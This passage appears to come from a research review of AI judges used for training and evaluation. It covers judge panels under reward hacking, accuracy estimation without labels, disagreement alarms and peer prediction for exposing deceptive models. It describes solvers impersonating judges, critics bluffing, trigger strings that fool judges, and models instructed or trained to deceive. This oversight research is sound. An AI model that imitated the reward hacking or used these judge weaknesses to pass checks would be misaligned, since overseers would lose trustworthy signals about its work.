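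Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. Its test costs about $500 per question and is useful for ruling out bad debate formats before a full training run.

Selection can also favor critiques that are persuasive for the wrong reason. One problem asked how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The solver guessed a formula, and a critic tested it on a center with two neighbors, where the formula gives 6. The critic claimed that the correct value was 4, and the judge rejected the solver's program with near certainty. The judge was right to reject it, even though the critic's calculation was wrong. The correct value is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbor and four more, on average, to reach the second.

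### Panels as a source of reward

A panel makes reward hacking harder if its members make different errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze a model that generates K answers and submits the one with the highest average score from J judges. Each judge's error has a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks only the second part:

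variance of the panel's error = variance of the shared part + (variance of the individual part) / J

If v is this variance and the errors have roughly bell-shaped tails, the panel overrates the chosen answer by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any constant bias on that question. The next table gives this limit in standard deviations of a single judge's error. It uses the correlation of 0.391 from Kohli's nine judges only as an illustration, because their verdicts were categories, not scores.

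| Panel | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Nine judges with independent errors | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited judges with a correlation of 0.391 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Nine correlated judges facing a search through 10,000 answers have about the same limit as one judge facing a search through 100. Requiring unanimity doesn't remove the shared errors either. Zhou had judges from three model families grade Qwen3's wrong answers. The judges unanimously accepted 44 percent of them before Qwen3 was trained and 55 percent afterwards, even though it had trained only on its own verdicts.

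Adding different kinds of judge may help more. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83, although a higher effective number didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

Afrin and Shihab tested a panel of five real judges by having it pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The panel picked a correct answer 10 percent of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and it overrated its choices less. About 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the panel failed on most of the problems it could have gotten right. None of the more complicated ways of combining scores clearly picked better answers than a plain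 average.

As with votes, judges can agree on a score and still share an error. They may all give an answer 8 out of 10 when it deserves only a 6. Using a stronger judge as the reference doesn't solve this, because its own mistakes then look like errors shared by the panel. Afrin and Shihab compared two possible reference judges and found that the two judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

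### A floor for the judge throughout training

A judge used for training should therefore keep its MCC above a floor on fresh outputs throughout training. The developer sets aside questions with known answers and does not use those answers to compute the reward. At regular checkpoints, the current solver answers these questions, the current critic (if there is one) responds, and the judge gives its verdicts. If MCC drops below the floor, the developer stops training and returns to the last checkpoint that passed.

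MCC suits this purpose because it falls both when a solver impersonates the judge, which lowers specificity, and when a critic bluffs, which lowers sensitivity. None of these experiments establishes what the floor should be, but a developer could derive it from the error rates it can tolerate. For example, if the developer can tolerate a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and 65 percent of answers are correct, the floor would be an MCC of 0.70.

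MCC also depends on the share of correct answers, so the same judge would score only 0.45 once the solver is right 95 percent of the time. The developer should therefore track sensitivity and specificity as well.

Repeated checks also need larger samples. Under the earlier rule for showing that specificity exceeds 0.80, the judge must reject at least 87 of 100 wrong answers. A judge whose specificity is always 0.90 passes one such check 88 percent of the time, but it passes 20 in a row only 7 percent of the time. If each check instead used 400 wrong answers and required at least 334 rejections, the same judge would almost always pass all 20. Checks of this size are practical when a program can compare each new answer with an answer key, but much less so when people have to label new outputs at every checkpoint.

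The experiment by Wells and colleagues suggests that the criterion will sometimes stop a run while the solver is still improving. A developer who only wants a better solver could instead track its accuracy on the known-answer questions. The floor on MCC is for developers who also rely on the verdicts, or who need some assurance that the reward still tracks correctness on tasks without an answer key.

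### Training without known answers

A developer with no answer key can't tell from a rising reward whether the solver is getting better or the judge is getting worse. In the Google DeepMind runs without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, so stopping at the highest reward would have been too late. The same problem arises when training on peer-prediction scores, which reward answers for how well they predict other answers.

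Copying the stopping point from a similar task with known answers is risky because a change in the judge or the data can move the peak. The solver exploited the weakened judge sooner than the normal one, and using only a fifth of the training problems sped up the whole process.

Developers can spot some warning signs without labels, such as solutions that impersonate the judge or a critic that wins nearly every debate. These signs can justify stopping a run, but their absence doesn't justify continuing it, because a developer who searches for impersonation will miss a trick that nobody has described yet.

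The best available option is to mix questions with known answers into the training tasks and check the judge on fresh answers to similar held-out questions. This assumes that the judge fails on tasks with and without known answers at about the same time. If the judge can solve math problems but can't evaluate a research plan, the solver may learn to mislead it about research plans while the judge's MCC on math remains high.

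## Estimating judge accuracy from votes alone

A tester who doesn't know the right answers can still learn something about the judges' accuracy from how often they agree. Two very accurate judges must agree often, while two judges that guess on yes-or-no items agree only about half the time. If the judges err independently, the tester can estimate each judge's accuracy from their agreement rates. The same calculation can produce a precise but wrong estimate if their errors are not independent.

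### Three judges with independent errors

Suppose judges A, B and C each accept or reject the same large set of programs. A and B agree on 74 percent of them, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. Assume that the judges err independently and that each is equally accurate on correct and wrong programs. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if *p* is a judge's accuracy,

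agreement of A and B = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B)

The algebra is easier with q = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge that tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect judge. The formula then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = q_A × q_B

The three agreement rates give three equations:

- q_A × q_B = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48
- q_A × q_C = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32
- q_B × q_C = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives q_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So q_A is 0.8, and A is right 90 percent of the time. Then q_B is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and q_C is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so B is right 80 percent of the time and C is right 70 percent of the time.

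The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. In that case the accuracies would be 10, 20 and 30 percent, and the judges would agree with each other exactly as often. Votes alone can't distinguish a panel from one in which every judge's accuracy and error rate are swapped, so the tester has to assume that the judges beat chance.

The estimates are also sensitive to sampling error. With 200 programs, an agreement rate near 62 percent has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If B and C happened to agree on 59 percent of the programs instead of 62, the estimate for A would rise from 90 to 96 percent.

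Platanios, Blum and Mitchell published relations of this kind in 2014 and called them agreement equations.

### What happens when two judges are copies

Now suppose that A and B are the same model under two names, C is independent of them, and all three are right 70 percent of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of programs, so the three products are 1, 0.16 and 0.16. The same calculation gives q_A² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1. The estimated accuracies are therefore 100 percent for A and B and 58 percent for C.

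These estimates reproduce the observed agreement rates exactly, so nothing in the data looks wrong. A tester who trusted the estimates would ignore C and treat every verdict from A as certain, although 30 percent of A's verdicts are wrong.

Three judges give as many equations as unknowns, so no equation is left to check the assumption of independence. A fourth judge, D, makes a check possible. If all four err independently, the products estimated from each pair's votes must satisfy (q_A × q_B) × (q_C × q_D) = (q_A × q_C) × (q_B × q_D). If D is also independent of the copies and right 70 percent of the time, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is about 0.03, which shows that the judges' errors are not all independent.

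This check doesn't catch an error that all the judges share. Suppose four judges accept programs with tidy comments and reject the others, whether or not the programs work. If each independently recognizes tidy comments 90 percent of the time, all the products match and the calculation gives an accuracy of 90 percent. That is the judges' accuracy at recognizing tidy comments, which may be unrelated to how well they find bugs.

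### The Dawid-Skene model

The equations above assume that a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong programs. The first scheduling judge did not meet this assumption, since it had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.30. Dawid and Skene dropped the assumption in their 1979 method for estimating how accurately doctors reviewed medical cases when nobody knew the correct assessments.

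The model gives every judge its own error table, which lists how likely the judge is to return each verdict for each correct label. With three judges and yes-or-no verdicts, the seven unknowns are each judge's sensitivity and specificity and the share of programs that are correct. Three judges can vote in eight patterns, whose shares add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

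The usual way to fit the model is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the correct labels.
2. Estimate each judge's error table as if those guesses were right.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step can overrule a majority. Suppose judges with accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent vote on a program, half of all programs are correct, and only the best judge accepts this one. The votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the program is correct and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is wrong. The program is therefore correct with a probability of 49 percent, so the best judge's vote almost cancels the other two.

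The model still assumes that the judges err independently once the correct label is fixed, so the two copies distort its estimates as well. The fitted error tables make the copies look nearly perfect, because near-perfect accuracy would explain why they never disagree. This may be one reason the method recovered so little of the accuracy that Kohli's nine judges lost to shared errors.

### Modelling a taste for length

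Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to model the shared errors directly. They assume that judges' scores depend on the quality of an answer and on confounders, which are other features that sway many judges at once, such as length. Their method starts from the correlations between judges and calculates how closely each pair is related once the scores of all the other judges are held fixed. It then splits these relationships into two parts:

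relationships between judges = direct links between a few pairs − influences on many judges at once

The minus sign comes from the algebra of inverse covariance matrices. Two versions of the same model might have a direct link. Quality and a preference for length would both belong to the second part, so the method still has to identify which shared influence is quality.

For graded scores, a version called CARE-SVD assumes that the strongest influence the judges share is quality. To separate the influences, it also assumes that they are independent, differ in strength, and affect the judges in orthogonal patterns.

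For yes-or-no verdicts and preferences, CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three groups and assumes that the groups err independently once an answer's quality and the confounder are fixed. It then applies the three-judge calculation to the groups instead of to single judges. If the confounder is length, an answer can be good and long, good and short, bad and long, or bad and short. The method estimates how the judges score each of these four kinds and labels the two highest-scoring kinds as good.

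That last step fails if length affects the judges' scores more than quality does. Suppose they give 8 points to good long answers, 7 to bad long ones, 5 to good short ones and 4 to bad short ones. The two highest-scoring kinds are both long, so the method would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small set of human ratings can show which influence is quality.

The tests covered 12 benchmark tasks and used 11 to 20 small open models as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. Six tasks used graded scores, and CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six. Its largest reported reduction, 26.8 percent, is relative to a majority vote on the UltraFeedback dataset, where the average error fell from 0.851 to 0.623. A plain average of the scores had an error of 0.686 on the same dataset. Compared with the better of these two simple methods on each task, CARE-SVD reduced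 error by 5 to 25 percent.

The other six tasks were to decide whether a comment was toxic or which of two answers people preferred. The next table shows how often each method gave the right label.

| Task | Majority vote | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
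| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor, the version meant for such tasks, beat both the majority vote and the plain average on all six. It beat the better of the two by as much as 13 points, a much larger gain than reweighting gave Kohli's panel. But the table also shows that a method can do worse than a majority vote when its assumptions don't fit. Dawid-Skene did 10 points better than a majority vote on Summarize but 15 points worse on PKU-BETTER, and CARE-SVD did 8 points worse on SHP. A tester with no labels could not have known which estimates were good and which were bad.

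Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the confounders matched visible features of the text. On reviews of scientific papers, the strongest confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which is consistent with a preference for longer reviews. On PKU-SAFER, the corresponding correlation was only 0.12, so most of what the confounder represents there is unknown.

In another test, every answer was wrong and contained a short trigger that tends to fool judges, such as a semicolon or the words "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted 44 to 67 percent of these answers, depending on the trigger. CARE-Tensor accepted none of the answers with two of the six triggers, but 37 to 50 percent of those with the other four. Modelling the shared error helped, but nobody could have known from the votes how much of it remained.

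### Reliability from pairwise comparisons

Many judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. The standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a strength *s* and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend on the difference in strength. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, added one number per judge, σ, that describes how blurred the judge's view of that difference is:

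probability that a judge prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂) / σ))

If answer 1 is stronger by 1 unit, a judge with a σ of 0.5 has an 88 percent chance of preferring it, while a judge with a σ of 2 has only a 62 percent chance. The model estimates all the strengths and σ values together, without labels, so judges with a lower σ have more influence on the ranking.

Qian and colleagues tried this with eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 100 articles in SummEval, each judge compared every pair of 16 summaries in both orders. The researchers measured the rank correlation between these rankings and human scores, where 100 would be a perfect match.

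| Method | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Averaging the judges' probabilities | 45.15 |
| Bradley-Terry with all judges equal | 49.40 |
| Bradley-Terry with a σ for each judge | 50.50 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B) with Bradley-Terry | 50.40 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Estimating the judges' reliability added 1.1 points, and the panel of eight then did about as well as its best member. On Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue responses, the ordinary model similarly added about 4 points and the reliability estimates added 1 more.

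The estimated sharpness, 1/σ, had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge matched people on SummEval, and 0.90 with the judge's internal consistency, measured by how rarely it preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. So σ largely measures consistency. It can indicate accuracy when poor judges are erratic, as the weakest model in this panel was. But a judge that always prefers the longer summary would never produce such a cycle, so it would look very sharp. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without ground truth, nobody can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

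The method also needs the probabilities a judge assigns to its possible verdicts. Qian and colleagues could get these only from open models.

### Reliability from small test sets

Dawid-Skene needs a lot of data when judges give grades. On a five-point scale, each judge's error table has 25 cells, so a panel of five has 125. Ahn (2026) calculates in *AGORA* that with 50 items, 86 percent of these cells contain fewer than five observations.

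Ahn's method uses five numbers per judge instead of 25. It borrows a model from educational testing that places every item on one scale of quality, θ, and describes each judge by a sensitivity α and four thresholds β:

probability of a grade of at least k = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − β_k)))

A lenient judge has low thresholds, so it may give a 4 where a severe but equally informative judge gives a 2. A judge whose grades hardly change with quality has an α near zero, and the method lowers that α further so that the judge has almost no influence.

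The main panel consisted of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open models. The next table gives the rank correlation with human scores, first for all items and then for random samples of 50.

| Test set | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | CARE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, all 1,600 items | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.544 | 0.556 |
| SummEval, 50 items | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat, all 360 items | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
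| Topical-Chat, 50 items | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.662 | 0.696 |
| WMT22 translations, all 19,725 items | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| WMT22 translations, 50 items | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

AGORA and Dawid-Skene performed almost equally on the full SummEval set, but AGORA did better with only 50 items. Ahn also drew 60 random panels of five from a pool of 14 models. With 50 items, AGORA beat Dawid-Skene in 98 percent of the panels on SummEval and in all of them on Topical-Chat.

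Dawid-Skene is a weak baseline at that size, though. In a separate draw of 30 random panels, it did worse than a plain average on all three benchmarks. AGORA beat the plain average by 0.008 on SummEval and 0.003 on Topical-Chat, but did not beat it on WMT22. For a typical panel with 50 items, a tester would lose very little by averaging the scores.

AGORA is more useful when the judges vary widely in quality. When Ahn added as many as eight judges that graded at random, the plain average's score on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. A tester can estimate AGORA's advantage without labels by checking how much the judges differ in their average correlation with the rest of the panel. AGORA gained more over a plain average when that spread was wider.

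In a harder comparison for AGORA, Ahn used a quarter of the labelled items to pick the five judges that best matched people, and tested on the rest. The panel's combined scores beat its best single judge by 0.015 to 0.046 on these held-out items, but choosing the panel required human labels.

Random judges are easy to filter out because they agree with nobody. But judges with a common bias agree with one another, and AGORA, like Dawid-Skene, would treat that agreement as evidence of accuracy. Ahn leaves dependence between judges to future work. Still, the trust weights (α²) had rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.82 with how well each of the 14 judges matched people, so they are a reasonable way to decide which judges to examine first.

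α and σ are less useful for a pass criterion because they rank judges relative to the others on the panel. Neither is an error rate that a tester could compare with a required specificity of 0.80. Dawid-Skene does estimate error rates, but its estimates are reliable only to the extent that its independence assumption holds.

### What disagreement proves

How often two judges disagree limits how accurate both can be, even when the correct answers are unknown. Suppose they disagree on 25 of 100 yes-or-no items. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those items, so together they have made at least 25 mistakes. If both were right on at least 90 percent of the items, they would have made at most 20 mistakes between them. At least one judge is therefore less than 90 percent accurate on these items, however much the judges' errors overlap.

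Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel has developed this reasoning into what he calls a logical or no-knowledge alarm. The tester states a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge reach it. The basic version uses only the number of times each judge gave each verdict, which is even less information than the example above uses.

In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) applied their alarm to three models that checked another model's answers to 281 arithmetic problems. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as wrong, Claude Haiku 146, and GPT-4 Turbo 234. They required each judge to grade correctly more than half of the wrong answers and more than half of the correct ones.

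Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo can't both have judged more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the wrong answers correctly. Mistral Large flagged only 27 answers as wrong, so it can have caught more than half of the wrong ones only if there were fewer than 54. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 47 answers, so it can have accepted more than half of the correct ones only if there were fewer than 94, which would make more than 187 of the 281 answers wrong. Both can't be true, so the alarm goes off.

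The alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault. According to the answer key, 237 answers here were wrong and 44 were correct. Mistral caught only 26 of the wrong answers, or 11 percent. GPT-4 Turbo caught 89 percent of them but accepted only 21 of the correct answers, or 48 percent, so both judges failed. The alarm doesn't go off for either of the other two pairs, even though each contains a judge that failed. It doesn't go off for Mistral and Claude Haiku, for instance, because both would meet the requirement if 40 answers were wrong.

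Outside knowledge can identify which judge is faulty. If the tester had known that the model being graded got at least 54 of the 281 problems wrong, Mistral's 27 rejections would have been enough to disqualify Mistral as a judge without using a second judge.

### The 25 comparisons from MT-Bench

The reasoning is harder to do by hand when there are more than two possible verdicts. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns it into a linear program, in which a computer looks for numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions.

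His example has 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, each graded by GPT-4 and by the combined vote of the researchers who created the benchmark. The options are answer A, answer B or a tie. The researchers chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

An answer key for 25 items with three labels can have 351 different combinations of totals, from 25 A's to 25 ties. For each combination, the unknowns are the number of times each grader gave each verdict when each label was correct. They have to be whole numbers, zero or larger, that satisfy these conditions:

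- For each verdict, a grader's counts add up to the number of times it gave that verdict.
- For each correct label, a grader's counts add up to the number of items with that label in the key.
- For each correct label, the share of right verdicts is at least the required accuracy.

The alarm goes off if none of the 351 combinations can satisfy the conditions. For example, a key with 8 A's, 9 B's and 8 ties can't satisfy a 50 percent requirement, because GPT-4 declared only 3 ties and so would be right on at most 3 of the 8 ties.

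Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any requirement above 46 percent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the same 25 comparisons to argue that at least one grader must be below 50 percent on some label. Both claims seem mistaken, because the next table shows an answer key under which both graders do better than they allow.

| Correct label (number of items) | Researchers | GPT-4 |
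|---|---|---|
| A is better (6) | 5 right, 1 called a tie | 4 right, 2 called B |
| B is better (15) | 10 right, 5 called ties | 15 right |
| Tie (4) | 4 right | 3 right, 1 called B |

The verdicts add up to the observed totals, and each grader is right on at least two thirds of the items for every label. The alarm should therefore go off only for requirements above two thirds. For each grader to be right on more than two thirds of the items for every label, the key could have at most 5 A's, because GPT-4 chose A only 4 times. By the same reasoning, it could have at most 14 B's and 4 ties. These limits add up to 23 items, but the key must cover 25.

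The error doesn't affect the method, but it changes what the example shows. Judged against the majority of the human experts, the researchers were right on only 1 of the 4 items where A was better, and GPT-4 was right on at most 1 of the 7 ties. Both graders were therefore less than 50 percent accurate on at least one label, and an alarm set at 50 percent would have missed this.

The alarm can miss failures partly because it uses only the totals. If one judge accepts the first 50 of 100 programs and another accepts the last 50, their totals are identical, although they disagree on every program. Corrada-Emmanuel has a second set of equations that compare verdicts item by item and catch such cases. They wouldn't have helped with the MT-Bench comparisons, because the key in the table also fits the published counts of how the two graders' verdicts paired up.

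### Using the alarm as a pass criterion

Under the item-by-item version, if two judges giving yes-or-no verdicts must each be right on at least 90 percent of the items, they may disagree on at most 20 percent. A tester can set that limit in advance and apply it without labels.

The proof covers only the items in the test. Two judges that are each right 90 percent of the time in general, with independent errors, disagree on 18 percent of items on average, but they disagree on more than 20 of 100 items about a quarter of the time. When that happens, at least one of them has scored below 90 percent on the test, perhaps by bad luck. The tester needs at least 28 disagreements in 100 items, more than the 25 in the earlier example, to conclude with at most a 5 percent risk of error that at least one judge's underlying accuracy is below 90 percent.

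The more the judges' errors overlap, the less accurate the judges must be before the alarm goes off. If two equally accurate judges err independently, they disagree on more than 20 percent of items, on average, once their accuracy falls below about 89 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average in Kohli's panel, their accuracy must fall below about 79 percent. Two copies of the same judge never disagree, so the alarm never goes off, even if both are always wrong.

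Adding more varied judges makes the alarm more sensitive, but only up to a point. A judge that votes at random would disagree with the others and set off the alarm on any panel, without revealing anything about the other members. The test is therefore informative only if the tester has good reason to expect every judge to meet the requirement.

The alarm also assumes that the items have correct answers. If two judges disagree about which of two poems is better, perhaps neither is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same reasoning to human labels. The experts in MT-Bench agreed with each other about 80 percent of the time. If every comparison has one correct answer, at least one of two experts who agree at that rate must be wrong on at least 10 percent of the comparisons. This limit matters to a tester who uses such labels as a reference.

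When the alarm goes off, it is best to label the disputed items first. If people check the 25 items on which the two judges disagreed and find one judge wrong on 18, that judge's accuracy on the 100 items is at most 82 percent. The other judge was wrong on the other 7, so its accuracy is at most 93 percent. It could be far lower, because the two judges may have made the same mistake on many of the 75 items where they agreed. For the same reason, people can use the alarm to reject a panel but never to justify accepting one.

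## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

The methods above take the judges' answers as given and estimate how good they are. Peer prediction instead gives participants a reason to answer honestly, even when nobody can check their answers. Each participant's payment depends on how well their answer predicts someone else's. Economists designed it for people, and researchers now use similar scores to rank and train language models.

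### Paying people for honest opinions

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the peer-prediction method in 2005. Suppose a company pays two programmers to review programs but can't check their reviews. It knows from experience that each finds 70 percent of programs correct. The chance that one programmer finds a program correct is 85 percent when the other finds it correct and 35 percent when the other finds it wrong.

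The company treats the first programmer's report as a forecast of the second's. It pays the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability that this forecast gives to the second report, minus the logarithm of the probability without the forecast. A programmer who thinks a program is wrong and says so can expect

0.35 × ln(0.35 / 0.70) + 0.65 × ln(0.65 / 0.30) = 0.26

Claiming that the program is correct would earn −0.38 on average, so honesty pays.

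This only works if the second programmer is honest too. If both always say "correct" without reading anything, each scores ln(0.85 / 0.70) = 0.19 every time, while honest reviewers average 0.12. Neither can score higher by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) lists as a known weakness of the method that honesty is one equilibrium among many and that uninformative ones can score at least as high.

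The company also has to know the three percentages in advance. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, the two replies together reveal the prior beliefs that Miller's method requires. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half the respondents choose when the predicted share was a quarter. Its score is ln(0.50 / 0.25) = 0.69. If the predicted share had been three quarters, the score would be −0.41. People also score higher for accurate predictions.

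Honesty scores well here because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who like a film give higher estimates of how many others like it than people who dislike it do, so each group expects its own opinion to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium with a higher average score for answers than any other equilibrium. According to the restatement in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), the proof requires a large group, shared prior beliefs, and opinions that are independent once the overall split of opinion is fixed.

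### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several participant models answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target, and a separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

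If reading the source's answer raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.60, the source scores ln(0.60 / 0.25), or about 0.88. If the probability stays the same, the score is 0, and if it falls to 0.10, the score is about −0.92. Participants take turns in both roles, and each participant's final score is its average score as a source.

The expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with answers by "Alice" (the source) and "Bob" (the target), then the new question with Alice's answer. The researchers calculate the probability that the expert assigns to the exact text of Bob's answer, then repeat this without Alice's answers. They never ask the expert which answer is better. They need access to the expert's probabilities, but not to the participants'. Because the answers include full explanations, most of the score comes from the reasoning and wording.

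In a talk about the paper, Qiu and colleagues used a puzzle to explain why better answers should score higher. A circle of radius 1 rolls around a circle of radius 3, and the audience must say how many times it rotates and what other people would answer. The correct answer is 4, because the small circle's center travels around a circle of radius 4, but many people say 3. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can often guess that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to predict that others will say 4. A well-informed source should therefore help the expert predict a poorly informed target, but not the other way round.

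This intuition doesn't fit the formula if the expert's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the expert gives a 25 percent chance that Alice says 4, a 50 percent chance that Bob says 3, and a 20 percent chance of both. Learning Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's from 0.50 to 0.80, and learning Bob's raises the probability of Alice's from 0.25 to 0.40. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 1.6, so Alice and Bob get the same score. A consistent expert always produces a tie when there are only two participants. In a larger pool, a participant scores higher only if its answers are more closely related to those of the rest of the pool.

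### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. Reviewers who always say "correct" would now score zero, because an expert who knows their strategy learns nothing from their reports. Other equilibria can still score as well as honest reporting. For example, if every participant swaps "correct" and "wrong", and the expert knows it, their reports predict each other as well as honest reports would.

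Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic, and their second theorem relaxes it. If there are enough participants and experts, and their beliefs are drawn independently from the same population, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no one can expect to gain more than a small amount by lying.

The theorem's condition requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts for a question with four options, if everyone considers each option at least 1 percent likely and we allow a possible gain of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. Smaller pools may also work, but the theorem doesn't cover an experiment with four participants and one much weaker expert.

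Both theorems concern honest reports of beliefs, but an honestly reported belief may be false. Similar training probably gives models similar prior beliefs, which makes the first theorem's assumption more realistic. It may also lead them to make the same mistakes, and Hossain and colleagues found shared mistakes even among judges from different providers.

### Ranking models and detecting deception

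Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, with models of 135 million to 405 billion parameters. They used the correct answers only to evaluate the results. In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were the participants, and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters was the expert. The larger models tended to score higher. Across domains, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

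The second experiment tested whether the scores could expose deception. All participants in a given run were copies of one model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. The researchers instructed some to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. The experts had 135 million to 7 billion parameters. For comparison, the same experts also acted as ordinary judges, rating each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers measured how well each kind of score predicted which participants were honest.

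Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it can't work out the answer itself, so a misleading source does more damage. They found the same trend with participants from different model families and with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

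A weaker expert isn't always better. In another test with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the models. When the participants were Qwen2.5-7B, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80 percent of questions, while one with 3 billion did so on only 44 percent. But the highest rate, 81 percent, came from an expert nearly five times larger than the participants. A consistent expert would have produced only ties, so these results depend on inconsistencies in the experts' probabilities, which may be why the results vary so much.

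Detecting deception also differs from detecting errors. The next table shows how strongly each kind of score correlated with whether an answer was correct. The participating models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
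| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher than correct ones on average. The explanation about weak experts predicts that the score becomes less informative as the expert improves, but not that it reverses. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. That can't be the main reason, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated two equal groups would have a correlation of about 0.80 with the label.

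### Training a deceptive model to be truthful

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer questions and told one of them to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer.

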